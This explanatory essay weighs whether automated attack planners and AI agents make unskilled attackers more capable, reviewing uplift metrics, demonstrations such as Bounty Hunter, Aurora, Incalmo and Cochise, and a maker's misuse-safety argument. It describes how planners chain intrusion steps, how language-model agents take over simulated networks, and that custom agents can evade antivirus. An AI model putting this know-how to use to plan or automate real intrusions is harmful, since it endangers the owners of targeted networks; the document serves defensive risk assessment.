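# Do automated attack planners make unskilled attackers more capable? The claim and the evidence

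## What the claim says and what "uplift" means

An attack planner is software that chooses each next step in breaking into a computer network. Many planners also carry the steps out. Researchers and security firms build them so that defenders can test their own networks without paying an expert to attack by hand every time. The worry is that if software decides the steps of an intrusion, the person who starts it no longer needs to know them. Some makers raise this worry themselves. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) wrote in *Bounty Hunter* that their planner allows the compromise of a target "without extensive security expertise", and then gave reasons for thinking the danger small.

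Governments make a broader version of the claim about artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They gave no figures. They also combined two different effects in one sentence, since existing attackers could become faster without any newcomers joining them.

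### What a skilled intruder contributes

Whether a planner can substitute for skill depends on what the skill consists of. In *A "sophisticated attack"?*, a study of the division of labour in cybercrime, Collier and Clayton (2022) described the people who carry out intrusions as having knowledge of techniques and tools, practical skill, and much tacit knowledge that comes only with experience. Few of them discover new weaknesses. They mostly work through a list of known exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), sometimes combining them inventively, and the criminals among them usually belong to teams in which someone else makes money from the access.

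A skilled intruder chooses the steps of an attack, writes or adapts tools to suit the target, avoids detection, finds another way when a step fails, and profits from the result. A planner takes over choosing the steps. It can also take over part of the recovery from failed steps if it reads the outcome of each action before choosing the next. Its tools come from its action library, the stock of ready-made attack actions from which it chooses, and it can't create a working action for a target if nobody has added one. It can choose the action less likely to be detected, but it can't make an action harder to detect. It doesn't sell stolen data or negotiate ransoms.

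Adversary emulation is the authorised imitation of real attackers to test or train defenders, and most attack planners belong to this field. An attack chain is the series of stages from finding a target to reaching the final goal. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-known version, which comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin and has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

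An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so the weakest stage matters more than intuition suggests. If an attacker has an 80% chance at each of the seven stages, given success at the stage before, the chance of finishing is 0.8 to the seventh power, about 21%. Help that makes one stage certain raises this only to 26%. If one stage is instead at 10% and the other six are at 80%, the overall chance is under 3%, and raising the weak stage to 80% multiplies it by eight. Rodriguez and colleagues call such stages bottlenecks, and argue that the main danger of AI lies in making them cheap. How much a planner helps a novice therefore depends on whether the novice's bottleneck is choosing the next step or getting a working tool past the defences.

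ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, describes attackers' behaviour in finer detail. It sorts specific techniques under 15 tactics, or goals. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues count two tactics before the break-in, one for the break-in itself, and twelve after it. A tool that starts inside a network can therefore cover most of the catalogue without breaking in.

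"Agent" has two meanings here. A remote agent is a small program on a target machine that carries out an emulation tool's commands without making decisions. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. An AI agent can also write new code during an intrusion, so it could in principle do some of the tool-making that an ordinary planner leaves to people.

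### Skill, ability and the script kiddies

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the clearest recent statement of the worry in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), a response to the Five Eyes statement. Schneier argued that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but the threat rested on what they knew. "Script kiddies", a mocking name for people who run attack tools written by others, knew very little, and the number of possible attackers grew as the tools spread. Schneier argued that AI widens the gap again because it can act with minimal instruction.

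Schneier argues that professional training restrains people who could do harm. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to bring down bridges, but hardly any do, because their long training teaches them a moral code along with the skill. Someone who gets the ability from a tool skips that training and the moral code that comes with it. The analogy seems to fit computer crime only loosely, since people can learn those skills without joining a profession. Schneier also concedes that today's AI systems do better when skilled people use them, so everyone could become more capable while the gap between novices and experts stays the same or widens.

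The long history of script kiddies is also the first reason for doubt, because people have been making this argument for a quarter of a century. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) includes a graph in which attacks become more sophisticated from 1980 to 2000 while the average intruder's knowledge falls. The explanation was that experts build toolkits that novices can run with a mouse click. The graph's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, so it illustrates an opinion more than it reports a measurement. The paper was written at the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handled internet security incidents. CERT did count incidents, which rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet had meanwhile grown to nearly 150 million host computers, so the count doesn't show how much of the rise came from toolkits and how much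 from having far more computers to attack.

If Lipson was right, though, ready-made tools had removed much of the skill barrier long before anyone worried about AI, so a planner has less left to remove. Old tools still work on neglected systems. In 2015 British teenagers broke into the internet provider TalkTalk with a method that, as Collier and Clayton point out, was older than they were, and the regulator fined the company £400,000 for failing to take basic precautions. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, is therefore too optimistic when it says the harm from *script kiddies* is "usually minimal" because defenders know most of the tools. Collier and Clayton also argue that technical skill rarely decides who succeeds in cybercrime, since criminals can already buy most of it from one another. If so, an attack planner should be compared with what that market already offers, because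 comparing it with a novice who has nothing would overstate how much the planner helps.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a tool than people of the same skill do without it. For an intrusion, where an attempt either reaches its goal or doesn't, this comes down to a subtraction:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the tool} - \text{success rate without it}$$

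The users and non-users being compared must be equally skilled. If experts take up a planner more readily than novices, the comparison mostly measures expertise. The effect can also be negative, for example when a tool confidently recommends an approach that doesn't work. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". It also documents how loosely people use "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it to mean any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied the word to harmful use, and OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over an earlier one, with no human performance involved.

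Uplift can also be measured as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides performance with AI by performance without it. Suppose 5% of novices complete a test intrusion unaided and 15% complete it with a planner, while the figures for professional testers are 60% and 70%. Both groups gain 10 percentage points, or a hundred extra successes per thousand attempts, but the novices' success rate triples while the professionals' rises by a sixth. The difference is the useful measure for counting break-ins. Judging whether the tool changes who can attack also requires the ratio, reported with the starting rate, because a small gain on a small starting rate can produce a large ratio. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest is the smallest effect a safety study might need to detect, but it adds only four successes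 per thousand attempts.

Novices are often said to gain the most from AI. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of the company Nord Security says that they gain the most noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. This is nearly true by arithmetic if the gain is measured as a ratio, but a claim about how many novices end up succeeding needs data, and the article has none.

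When the starting rate is zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the tool has turned somebody incapable into a threat, which deserves the closest scrutiny. The idea is sound, but a small trial can raise the flag by chance. If none of twenty unaided novices succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all twenty would fail about 5% of the time.

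The size of the uplift also depends on what help people have without the planner. Marginal uplift is the improvement over what a person could already do with search engines, published tools and paid criminal services. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with no help, 12% with a search engine and free tools, and 15% when they also have a planner. The gain would be 13 points over novices with no help, but only 3 points over those with a search engine and free tools. Both figures would be correct, and a headline could use either. Even without AI, the comparison group can do well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers without an AI system successfully completed most of the test protocol, which left little room for an AI to improve on their results.

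Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a comparison in which the AI works alone, which is the most revealing one for attack planners. If the software does as well alone as it does with a novice using it, the novice contributes nothing except the decision to attack, and the claim holds in its strongest form. If the software alone fails where an expert using it succeeds, the expert still supplies something that a novice would have to find elsewhere.

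### Four effects that are easily confused

When people say that a tool "makes attackers more capable", they may mean that new people become able to attack, that existing attackers succeed more often, that they work faster, or that they reach more targets. The claim about unskilled attackers is only the first of these. Each of them can raise incident totals, so a higher total doesn't show which one occurred. For example, if 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed in a fifth of them, there are 200 intrusions. The total would rise to 400 if there were twice as many attackers, or if the same 100 worked twice as fast or succeeded twice as often.

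Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which adds speed and scale. Their first category includes both newcomers who start attacking and mediocre criminals who improve. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separate the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They also point out that reaching more targets can mean reaching better-defended ones, which differs from sending the same crude attack to more addresses.

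The effects call for different responses. Patching quickly may be enough against newcomers with old tools. If experts get faster, defenders have less time to patch, and keeping tools away from novices would hardly help.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of study covers the whole claim. The most direct way to show that the tool caused a difference is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it. From usage logs, researchers can see that people used AI and also attacked something, but not whether they would have failed without it. Benchmarks are fixed tests of a model with no human participants, so they don't measure uplift.

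| Evidence | Question it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool demonstrations | Can the planner complete an intrusion under conditions its makers set? | Whether a novice could arrange those conditions |
| Makers' safety arguments | Which obstacles do they expect to stop misuse? | Whether the obstacles hold |
| Trials with people | How much does access to the tool change success at a given level of skill? | Whether the change carries over to real targets |
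| Tests of AI agents | How far does a model get with little human help? | What a novice would add, or spoil |
| Studies of criminal forums | What do would-be offenders use and complain about? | What the silent ones do |
| Records of banned accounts | What have people tried to do with an AI service? | Whether they could have done it anyway |
| Incident reports | Has an unskilled person done real damage with such a tool? | How many others tried and failed |
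| Risk models | How much harm follows if the estimates are right? | Whether they are right |

Even for trials, researchers disagree about how much proof to require. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous tool is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, and they accept the usual significance threshold, a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool made no difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets that threshold at 0.5% for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. After trying its protocol on volunteers, the biology team concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe closely how the AI changes what people do.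 If novices did better with a planner, and a gap that large would occur by chance 2% of the time, the result would be a warning by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard but only suggestive by the 0.5% threshold.

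## What demonstrations of attack planners show

Makers of attack planners usually test their software by running it on a simulated network and recording whether it reaches a goal. These tests show, in more detail than any other public source, how much of an intruder's decision-making can be done by software and what people still have to supply beforehand.

### How a planner links actions

The method behind most planners dates from 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a general planning system unrelated to security. STRIPS describes each action by the conditions that must hold before it can run and what will be true afterwards. A program can use these descriptions to put actions in order without understanding what they do. For example, if copying a file requires its location and a search produces locations, the program can put the search first. It keeps matching results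 to requirements until it has a chain of actions that ends at the goal.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, identify the main attraction of this approach: the planner will always find a valid sequence of actions if one exists. This guarantee holds only within the descriptions the planner has, so even a perfect search can fail if an action is missing or a condition is written wrongly.

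Early attack planners worked out the whole plan before running the first action, an approach researchers call offline planning. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues include in this group a 2014 system for testing web applications and a 2020 system that built attack scenarios from only eight techniques. Offline planning suits a network whose layout and weaknesses are already known. But an intruder usually discovers these during the attack, and some actions fail. An online planner therefore picks one action, runs it, adds the result to its information about the network, and then picks the next.

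Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for adversary emulation, plans as the attack proceeds. A central server chooses actions and remote agents carry them out. The library holds over 1,700 actions, and users can attach rewards to particular ones, such as copying out sensitive files, so that the planner favours actions that lead to them. Caldera assumes that someone has already broken into the network. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten unfamiliar simulated company networks in *Incalmo*. Despite its large library, it succeeded on none of them and frequently attacked the machine it was operating from.

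### Bounty Hunter

Bounty Hunter is a plugin that gives Caldera a new planner and a way of breaking in. It keeps a set $K$ of everything it knows about the target. Each action $a$ has a reward $r_a$, a set of preconditions $C_a^{pre}$ and a set of postconditions $C_a^{post}$. The action can run once all its preconditions are in $K$, and if it succeeds the planner adds what it has learned:

$$K' = K \cup C_a^{post}$$

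In this definition, the attacker's knowledge can only grow, so the model can't represent a defender changing a stolen password halfway through the attack.

Several actions can usually run at any moment, and the planner needs a reason to prefer one. It gives each action a value that counts the rewards further down the chain:

$$f(a,d) = r_a \times g^d + \max\big(f(a_{\text{following}},\, d+1)\big)$$

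$d$ is the number of steps ahead, counting the action under consideration as zero, and $g$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions that could follow.

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with three file-handling actions: finding a sensitive folder, compressing it, and copying it out. The user only has to name the goal, copying the folder out, which has a reward of 1,000. The other two actions have the base reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.4. Compressing the folder is one step from the goal, so its value is 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding it is two steps away, so its value is 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 1,000 = 161.4. At the start, only the search can run, because the other two actions need a folder to work on. The search has a far higher value than any action that doesn't lead to the goal. Once it succeeds, the planner can compress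 the folder (401) and then copy it out (1,000).

The formula can also produce silly behaviour. A planner given the goal of copying out sensitive data takes the quickest route to it, so it may compress a folder containing a single file, send that off and stop. Users can correct this by adjusting the rewards or locking some actions until others have run, but they first have to notice the problem and understand why it happened.

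The main experiment targeted a small simulated Windows network with two workstations and a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions for all the machines. The researchers had deliberately weakened the network's settings, including by switching off the antivirus software. Bounty Hunter received only a range of network addresses and the name of one goal action, equivalent to taking control of the whole network. It reached the goal in about 12.5 minutes on an ordinary laptop that was also running the simulated network. Choosing each action took around 15 seconds, and most of the time went on running commands and waiting for remote agents to report back. When one action's search failed, the planner took another route, whereas a plan fixed in advance would have failed.

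That is a real result, given how little information an address range provides. But the planner's library of over 1,700 actions included 22 custom ones that the researchers had derived from MITRE's published emulation of a campaign by the hacking group APT29. Those 22 included the actions that the goal required, so the researchers knew beforehand that a solution existed. The shortest route after the break-in had four main actions. The difficulty was picking those four out of the large library, which the planner did.

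The break-in involved less planning than the rest of the attack. Bounty Hunter handles everything up to the first foothold in a separate component that doesn't use the reward formula. This component scans the network, compares the results with a list of short action sequences that users wrote in advance, and runs one that fits. If none fits, the planner doesn't start. With this component, the system covers all 15 ATT&CK tactics.

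Two further experiments tested how far users can vary the attacker's behaviour. In one, the planner took into account how easily defenders would notice each action. It used either a conspicuous or a quieter way of gathering the same information, depending on which kind of attacker the users had asked for. The researchers had written the quieter version and measured how many alerts each version set off. In the other experiment, the planner chose actions at random, favouring those with higher values. Over 1,000 runs it produced 999 different sequences, averaging nearly 16 actions. When the researchers raised the goal's reward from 1,000 to 10,000, the average fell to about five.

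The arithmetic explains the drop. Suppose 300 irrelevant actions worth 1 each can run at the same moment as a useful one worth 401. The useful action has a 57% chance of being chosen. The larger goal reward raises its worth to 4,001 and its chance to 93%. This variety helps train defenders, who would otherwise learn to recognise one fixed attack, but it has little bearing on whether a beginner could break into anything.

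Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues then added two more attack scenarios, one needing three new custom actions and the other four, and the planner handled both. They assume that anyone who adds an attack understands it well enough to state its conditions, which is reasonable for security researchers but would exclude most novices.

### Planners that use language models

Writing those conditions by hand for thousands of actions takes a long time. Aurora, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) described in *From Sands to Mansions*, uses a language model instead. The model reads the documentation of existing attack tools and fills in each action's preconditions and effects from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no suitable term, Aurora drops the action. An ordinary STRIPS-style planner then links the remaining 5,555 actions, which come from five tools.

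To check the model's work, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 150 actions themselves. The model's preconditions matched theirs for 93% of the actions and its effects for 86%. These figures depended heavily on prompts that led the model through the right questions for each type of action. When the researchers removed the prompts and supplied only the vocabulary, the model made mistakes on 58% of the actions. Aurora therefore still required expertise to create the vocabulary and prompts, but these cover thousands of actions.

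The researchers also measured how well the steps of Aurora's attacks fitted together. In 99.4% of steps, the action used or affected a file, process or other trace that another step also involved, compared with 54.6% for Caldera's ready-made attacks and 93.4% for attacks MITRE's experts had assembled by hand. By this measure, Aurora's attacks fit together about as well as the experts' do. Aurora also generated 250 attack chains, while MITRE's evaluations had yielded 17 in eight years. The comparison with Caldera doesn't isolate the planner's contribution, though, because Aurora also had a larger library. Aurora starts with much more information than Bounty Hunter, since it needs details of the target's operating systems, software, known vulnerabilities and network layout before it can plan an attack. If an action fails, Aurora removes it and replans the current stage of the attack.

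In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a team of professional testers gave them three isolated steps used by a hacking group called Silver Fox. The researchers wrote the conditions for those steps by hand, and Aurora added nine more actions to make a complete attack. Aurora connected the steps, a task that had previously required an expert, but the unusual steps still came from specialists.

Incalmo, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, reverses this division of work by having the language model plan the attack and mostly conventional code carry it out. The model chooses among five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Expert-written programs, which Singer and colleagues call task agents, turn each task into working commands. The model can also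 query a database of what the attack has found so far and a service that suggests possible routes through the network.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo five times on each of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one important machine or data set in any of the five attempts. They also removed parts of Incalmo one at a time, so their study is the most informative about what such a layer contributes.

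| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo, with the model Claude Sonnet 4 | Success on 37 of 40 networks |
| Same model with a command line and an expert-written prompt | Success on 3 of 40 |
| Complete Incalmo, with each of ten models | Success on 6 to 9 of 10 networks |
| Without the five broad tasks, same ten models | Success on none of 10 |
| Without the model's access to the database and route service | Success on 1 to 5 fewer networks out of 10 |
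| With language models replacing all the task agents | Success on none of 3 networks |

The standard for success is lenient, but Incalmo still outperformed the command-line version when success was required in all five attempts. It met this stricter standard on 28 of the 40 networks, and the command-line version met it on none. Incalmo obtained everything of value on only nine networks.

In the version without the broad tasks, the models still had 19 smaller ready-made actions, including working exploits, but couldn't string them together. The researchers' logs of the command-line version also suggest that models struggled to choose steps. Depending on the model, between 47% and 90% of what it tried was irrelevant to the goal. Sequencing wasn't the only obstacle, because the system also failed when it kept the five broad tasks but language models took over the work of the task agents. The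 models of that time needed help with choosing steps and with carrying them out, and Incalmo's designers supplied both.

Smaller models with Incalmo did better than larger models without it on nine of ten networks. This is only weak evidence that attack planners help unskilled people, because a small language model isn't much like a beginner. It has been trained on a great deal of text about network security and readily uses a programming interface.

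The simulated networks had no active defenders and contained only known vulnerabilities. In its summary of an earlier round of the work, Anthropic took the results as a sign that language models could reduce the barriers to complex attacks. It also acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would have to add new ones to threaten real networks.

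### Whether newer models still need the layer

If a planner's success depends on a layer that experts built, the planner can do only what that layer supports. A model that succeeds without the layer would considerably weaken this objection, since it could write the missing pieces itself.

Anthropic tested its models on the Incalmo networks with a standard collection of security tools but without Incalmo. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports some success on four networks, where Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure, but no model obtained anything important on five others. Anthropic concluded that specialised layers become less necessary as models improve. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) repeats Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the personal data in a simulation of the 2017 breach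 at the credit agency Equifax without the custom toolkit. In a more detailed comparison by Anthropic, the model succeeded in only two of five attempts, whereas the older Sonnet 3.5, also working without Incalmo, gave up before it found the target machines.

Planning software still helped Sonnet 4.5 on other targets. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on a benchmark drawn from 120 vulnerable software packages. It beat every earlier system they tried, but it lost track of long plans and used specialised tools poorly. They then built CheckMate, in which a STRIPS-style planner decides what to do next and the language model carries it out and reports what changed. CheckMate raised the success rate by over 20% and cut both time and cost by more than half. The gain in success was moderate compared with that of Sonnet 4, which went from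 near-total failure to near-total success with Incalmo.

By spring 2026, a very thin software layer was enough for at least one demanding test. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) connected newer models to a simulated Windows network through a 630-line program, about an eighth the size of Incalmo's core, with no library of prepared attacks. One copy of the model keeps a running plan and assigns tasks, and another works out the commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three of the network's domains (groups of machines under common administration) in three of five runs, and at least one domain in every run. Gemini 3 Flash cost an average of $1.75 an hour. The software started with a foothold inside the network, and Happe and Cito compare the target to a badly maintained small business.

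They add that even the split between planning and execution isn't strictly necessary, though their evidence for this is weaker than the rest. In trial runs, a simpler program without the split achieved an initial compromise but never a multi-stage attack, which suggests that some way to track a long plan was still useful. They also cite earlier findings that structured layers help smaller models. These are the easiest models for people to run on their own machines, so the layer may stay useful longest for people who use them that way.

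These studies used different networks and different standards of success, so their results don't form a single trend. Still, general-purpose models have clearly been taking over work that experts once had to put into an action library. Happe and Cito say their own program's offensive ability comes from its underlying models.

### The missing operator

Together, these systems are strong evidence that software can sequence the steps of an intrusion automatically. Software has done this with both a 50-year-old planning method and language models, on networks whose layout it had to discover. None of the demonstrations had novice participants, so they don't show whether such software makes unskilled attackers more capable.

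Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues write that their planner's speed "should outperform manual emulation", but they didn't time a human tester on the same network. Calculating uplift requires two success rates, one with the tool and one without. A demonstration provides at most the first, and only for the people who built the tool. Incalmo's result of 37 networks against 3 measures uplift for the language model, since it compares two ways of running the same model. It doesn't show what a person could have done with either, or with the free tools already available.

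The demonstrations leave people out partly on purpose. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain that human help makes systems hard to compare, because nobody can standardise how much each one receives, and that a tool's performance varies with its user's skill. Leaving people out makes sense for ranking software, but testing whether planners make unskilled attackers more capable requires measuring the effect of those differences in skill.

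Once Bounty Hunter was ready, its operator had to supply an address range and the name of a goal. A beginner who entered the same two things would presumably have got the same result in the same 12.5 minutes, so the operator's skill hardly matters in that narrow setting. Skill mattered earlier, when the researchers turned a documented campaign into 22 working actions, wrote down what each one required, and configured a network on which they would run. A novice with a real target would have to get that preparation from other people or, increasingly, from a model.

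## Whether disabled defences and missing parts limit misuse

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse Bounty Hunter, but they expect that working defences and missing attack actions will keep the danger small. Their argument has five premises.

1. Bounty Hunter can compromise a target "without extensive security expertise" on the user's part.
2. Common antivirus software detects and blocks Caldera's default remote agents, so an attack works only where someone has switched off the antivirus software and firewall or made exceptions for the tool.
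3. The break-in techniques in the public release are well known and deliberately weak.
4. The release leaves out the actions based on the APT29 campaign, which the main experiment needed.
5. People could add better techniques and custom remote agents, but this takes extensive expertise in attacking computers.

They conclude that the benefits of publishing the tool substantially outweigh the remaining risk. They add that its core planning method is well established, so it raises no new concerns.

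The conclusion follows only if attackers themselves need the expertise in the fifth premise. If they can use remote agents and actions that somebody else made, the difficulty of making them hardly matters. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues come close to this objection when they defend the tool's realism, writing that Caldera supports custom remote agents that antivirus software neither detects nor blocks. The protection in the second premise therefore lasts only until someone replaces the default parts.

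### How much working defences stop

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues give no success rate for Bounty Hunter against a network with its defences on. They switched off the antivirus software to follow MITRE's instructions for recreating the APT29 campaign. They mention blocking by antivirus software as a known limitation but don't measure it.

But tests of similar tools support them. In *Red Team Redemption*, Landauer, Mayer and colleagues (2024) installed nine open-source emulation tools on virtual machines and scored each on 80 questions. At least six of the nine, including Caldera, ran only after the researchers disabled the antivirus software or made an exception for the tool.

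Landauer and colleagues also asked 20 security professionals to rate the importance of 30 groups of features. The professionals cared most about a broad stock of ready-made attacks, the ability to create new ones, and running them automatically in chains. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues cite this survey as showing that users care relatively little whether defences disrupt a tool, and infer that testing with defences off is acceptable in practice. But Landauer and colleagues didn't ask why people test with defences off, and five of the 20 said they weren't familiar with such tools.

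A plausible reason is that testers have authority over the machines. They can make an exception in the settings, and they may only want to know whether their staff would notice an intruder who had already got past the antivirus software. An outsider can't normally change a machine's security settings without the control that the attack is meant to obtain. The second premise is therefore stronger than it first looks, because a requirement that takes a defender a few minutes to meet can stop an unskilled attacker completely.

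Defences limit misuse only where they are running, and nobody knows exactly how many targets lack them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 81% of businesses and 63% of charities said they had up-to-date malware protection. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one business in five and more than one charity in three lack it. Network firewalls were less common, at 74% of businesses and 45% of charities.

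These figures are only a rough guide, because each organisation reported on itself and gave one answer for all its machines. A company that reported having protection may still have a forgotten server without any, and some companies that reported none may have computers with built-in antivirus software running unnoticed. An unprotected machine may also be unreachable from the internet. The survey shows that poorly protected organisations aren't rare, but not how many of them an attacker using a planner could break into.

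### Whether others can supply the missing parts

In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson (2026) of the Swedish Defence Research Agency tested four tools on a simulated network of 56 machines. No antivirus software was running, which removed the first obstacle and helps to separate it from the second. The researchers gave each tool a foothold on one machine and six hours to work, and completed 283 runs.

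Caldera compromised an average of 7% of the other machines and succeeded only in runs where it started with an administrator's account. Two other public tools compromised none. Lore, the agency's own unreleased tool, compromised 97%.

Lore outperformed Caldera even though Caldera's library covers slightly more of the techniques in ATT&CK (54%, against Lore's 49%). Many of Caldera's actions exist only to leave traces for detection software to find, for example by opening the Windows calculator. Holm and Helgeson write that users typically have to customise Caldera before it becomes effective. They think Lore did well mostly because its rules made the necessary actions possible, and less because of the machine learning it uses to rank them.

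This is good evidence that missing parts are a real obstacle. Someone who downloads a standard tool and finds an undefended network may still get almost nowhere. Getting the tools to run also took skill. The researchers had to fix bugs in two and rejected two others, one because it worked only as a demonstration and one because it no longer worked with the software it depended on. The size of Lore's lead is less certain, since its own developers ran the comparison on a network similar to ones it had been exposed to before, and they ran Caldera with 162 actions and a simpler planner than Bounty Hunter's.

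However, the attack techniques in Lore are all open source, and the agency withholds only the software that selects and combines them. Similarly, the researchers derived Bounty Hunter's withheld actions from a library that MITRE publishes. Withholding those actions therefore only delays people who can redo the work. It stops people who can't, unless they can get the actions from someone who has.

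A novice might be able to buy the missing parts, since Collier and Clayton describe a market in technical skill, but that doesn't mean anyone sells parts for this particular planner. A novice who can pay for a working intrusion also has less use for a planner.

Sharing looks more worrying, because one expert could do the work once for thousands of users, but widely shared parts also reach defenders. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), a set of mathematical models from Georgetown University, therefore assumes that attackers would hesitate to share what they learn. It also points out that when defenders repair a weakness after one attack, they stop everyone else who relied on that weakness. This could partly explain why antivirus software recognises the public emulation tools so reliably. If so, someone has to keep supplying new parts, although old ones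 would still work against machines that nobody updates.

AI models are the most serious challenge to the fifth premise. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that the skill needed to use or build attack tools has dropped sharply. They write that researchers often defend releasing a prototype by saying it's too weak for real misuse, and that recent progress has undermined this defence. A tool built around a language model can become more dangerous after its release if someone replaces the model with a more capable one, and its maker can't control this. For example, they report that newer models made the Cochise program 16 to 25 times more successful.

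Bounty Hunter contains no language model, so it won't improve in this way by itself. It could improve if a model wrote the actions it lacks, much as Aurora's model wrote the conditions for existing actions. The missing-parts argument fails for a tool like Cochise, which has no action library to complete.

None of this shows that a novice can get working parts from a model. Happe and colleagues offer an ethical analysis without an experiment, and they acknowledge that non-experts lack the skill to judge whether a model's output does what it should. Still, whether a tool "requires extensive expertise" can change. The phrase reasonably described who could extend Caldera before AI models could write attack code, but it needs checking again with each new generation of models.

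### One chosen victim or any open network

The same tool can be nearly useless to one attacker and productive for another. Suppose a planner succeeds against 80% of unprotected networks and 2% of protected ones, and that 5% of networks are unprotected. These numbers are invented. Its chance against a network picked at random is:

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.059$$

That is a 5.9% chance of success, which is low for an attacker who wants to break into one particular company. But an attacker who will accept any target and tries 1,000 networks can expect to break into about 59, of which 40 are among the 50 unprotected networks and 19 are among the 950 protected ones.

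The total is sensitive to the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows.

| Assumption | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original example | 59 |
| 1% of networks are unprotected | 28 |
| 19% of networks are unprotected | 168 |
| Missing parts cut success on unprotected networks to 10% | 24 |

The 19% matches the share of British businesses that didn't report up-to-date malware protection, though that probably overstates how many networks are open to attack. The last row shows that withholding parts would prevent 35 of the 59 break-ins in this example, which is a large benefit, though the tool could still do harm.

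Even 5.9% may be too high for an attacker with one chosen victim. That figure is for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's defences. If the victim has working defences, the chance is 2%, and organisations worth singling out are probably better protected than average.

Repeating a failed attack is not a reliable solution either. Lohn explains that when attackers repeat the same technique against the same target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. If the attempts were independent, each with a 2% chance of success, a hundred of them would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. The 2% is better understood as meaning that two protected networks in a hundred have a gap that the planner can use. A thousand novices with the same planner and action library would make much the same attempt, and the other 98 networks would withstand all of them. Bounty Hunter's random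 mode changes this very little, because it mostly varies the order of the same actions.

AI agents could make attempts genuinely different from one another, which is the case that Lohn's models cover. If each of $n$ defences fails with probability $p$, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts gets past them all is:

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

If three defences each fail one time in ten, an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A fourth such defence reduces that to once in ten thousand. Adding one layer therefore cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts, which is why Lohn thinks layered defences could withstand very large numbers of AI-driven attacks.

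Attackers who learn from failure need far fewer attempts. In another of Lohn's models, a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and the average number of attempts required falls to $n(1-p)/p$. For the same three defences, that is 27 instead of about a thousand. Protection then depends on detecting the attacker. If defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each attempt, only about 6% of attackers would get through 27 attempts undetected.

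Lohn calls these models simplifications. Real defences can fail together, for example when one stolen administrator password opens several of them. Lohn also notes that a service exposed directly to the internet may have few layers. But for a single well-defended victim, the safety argument is still strong when the attackers are novices who all run the same planner.

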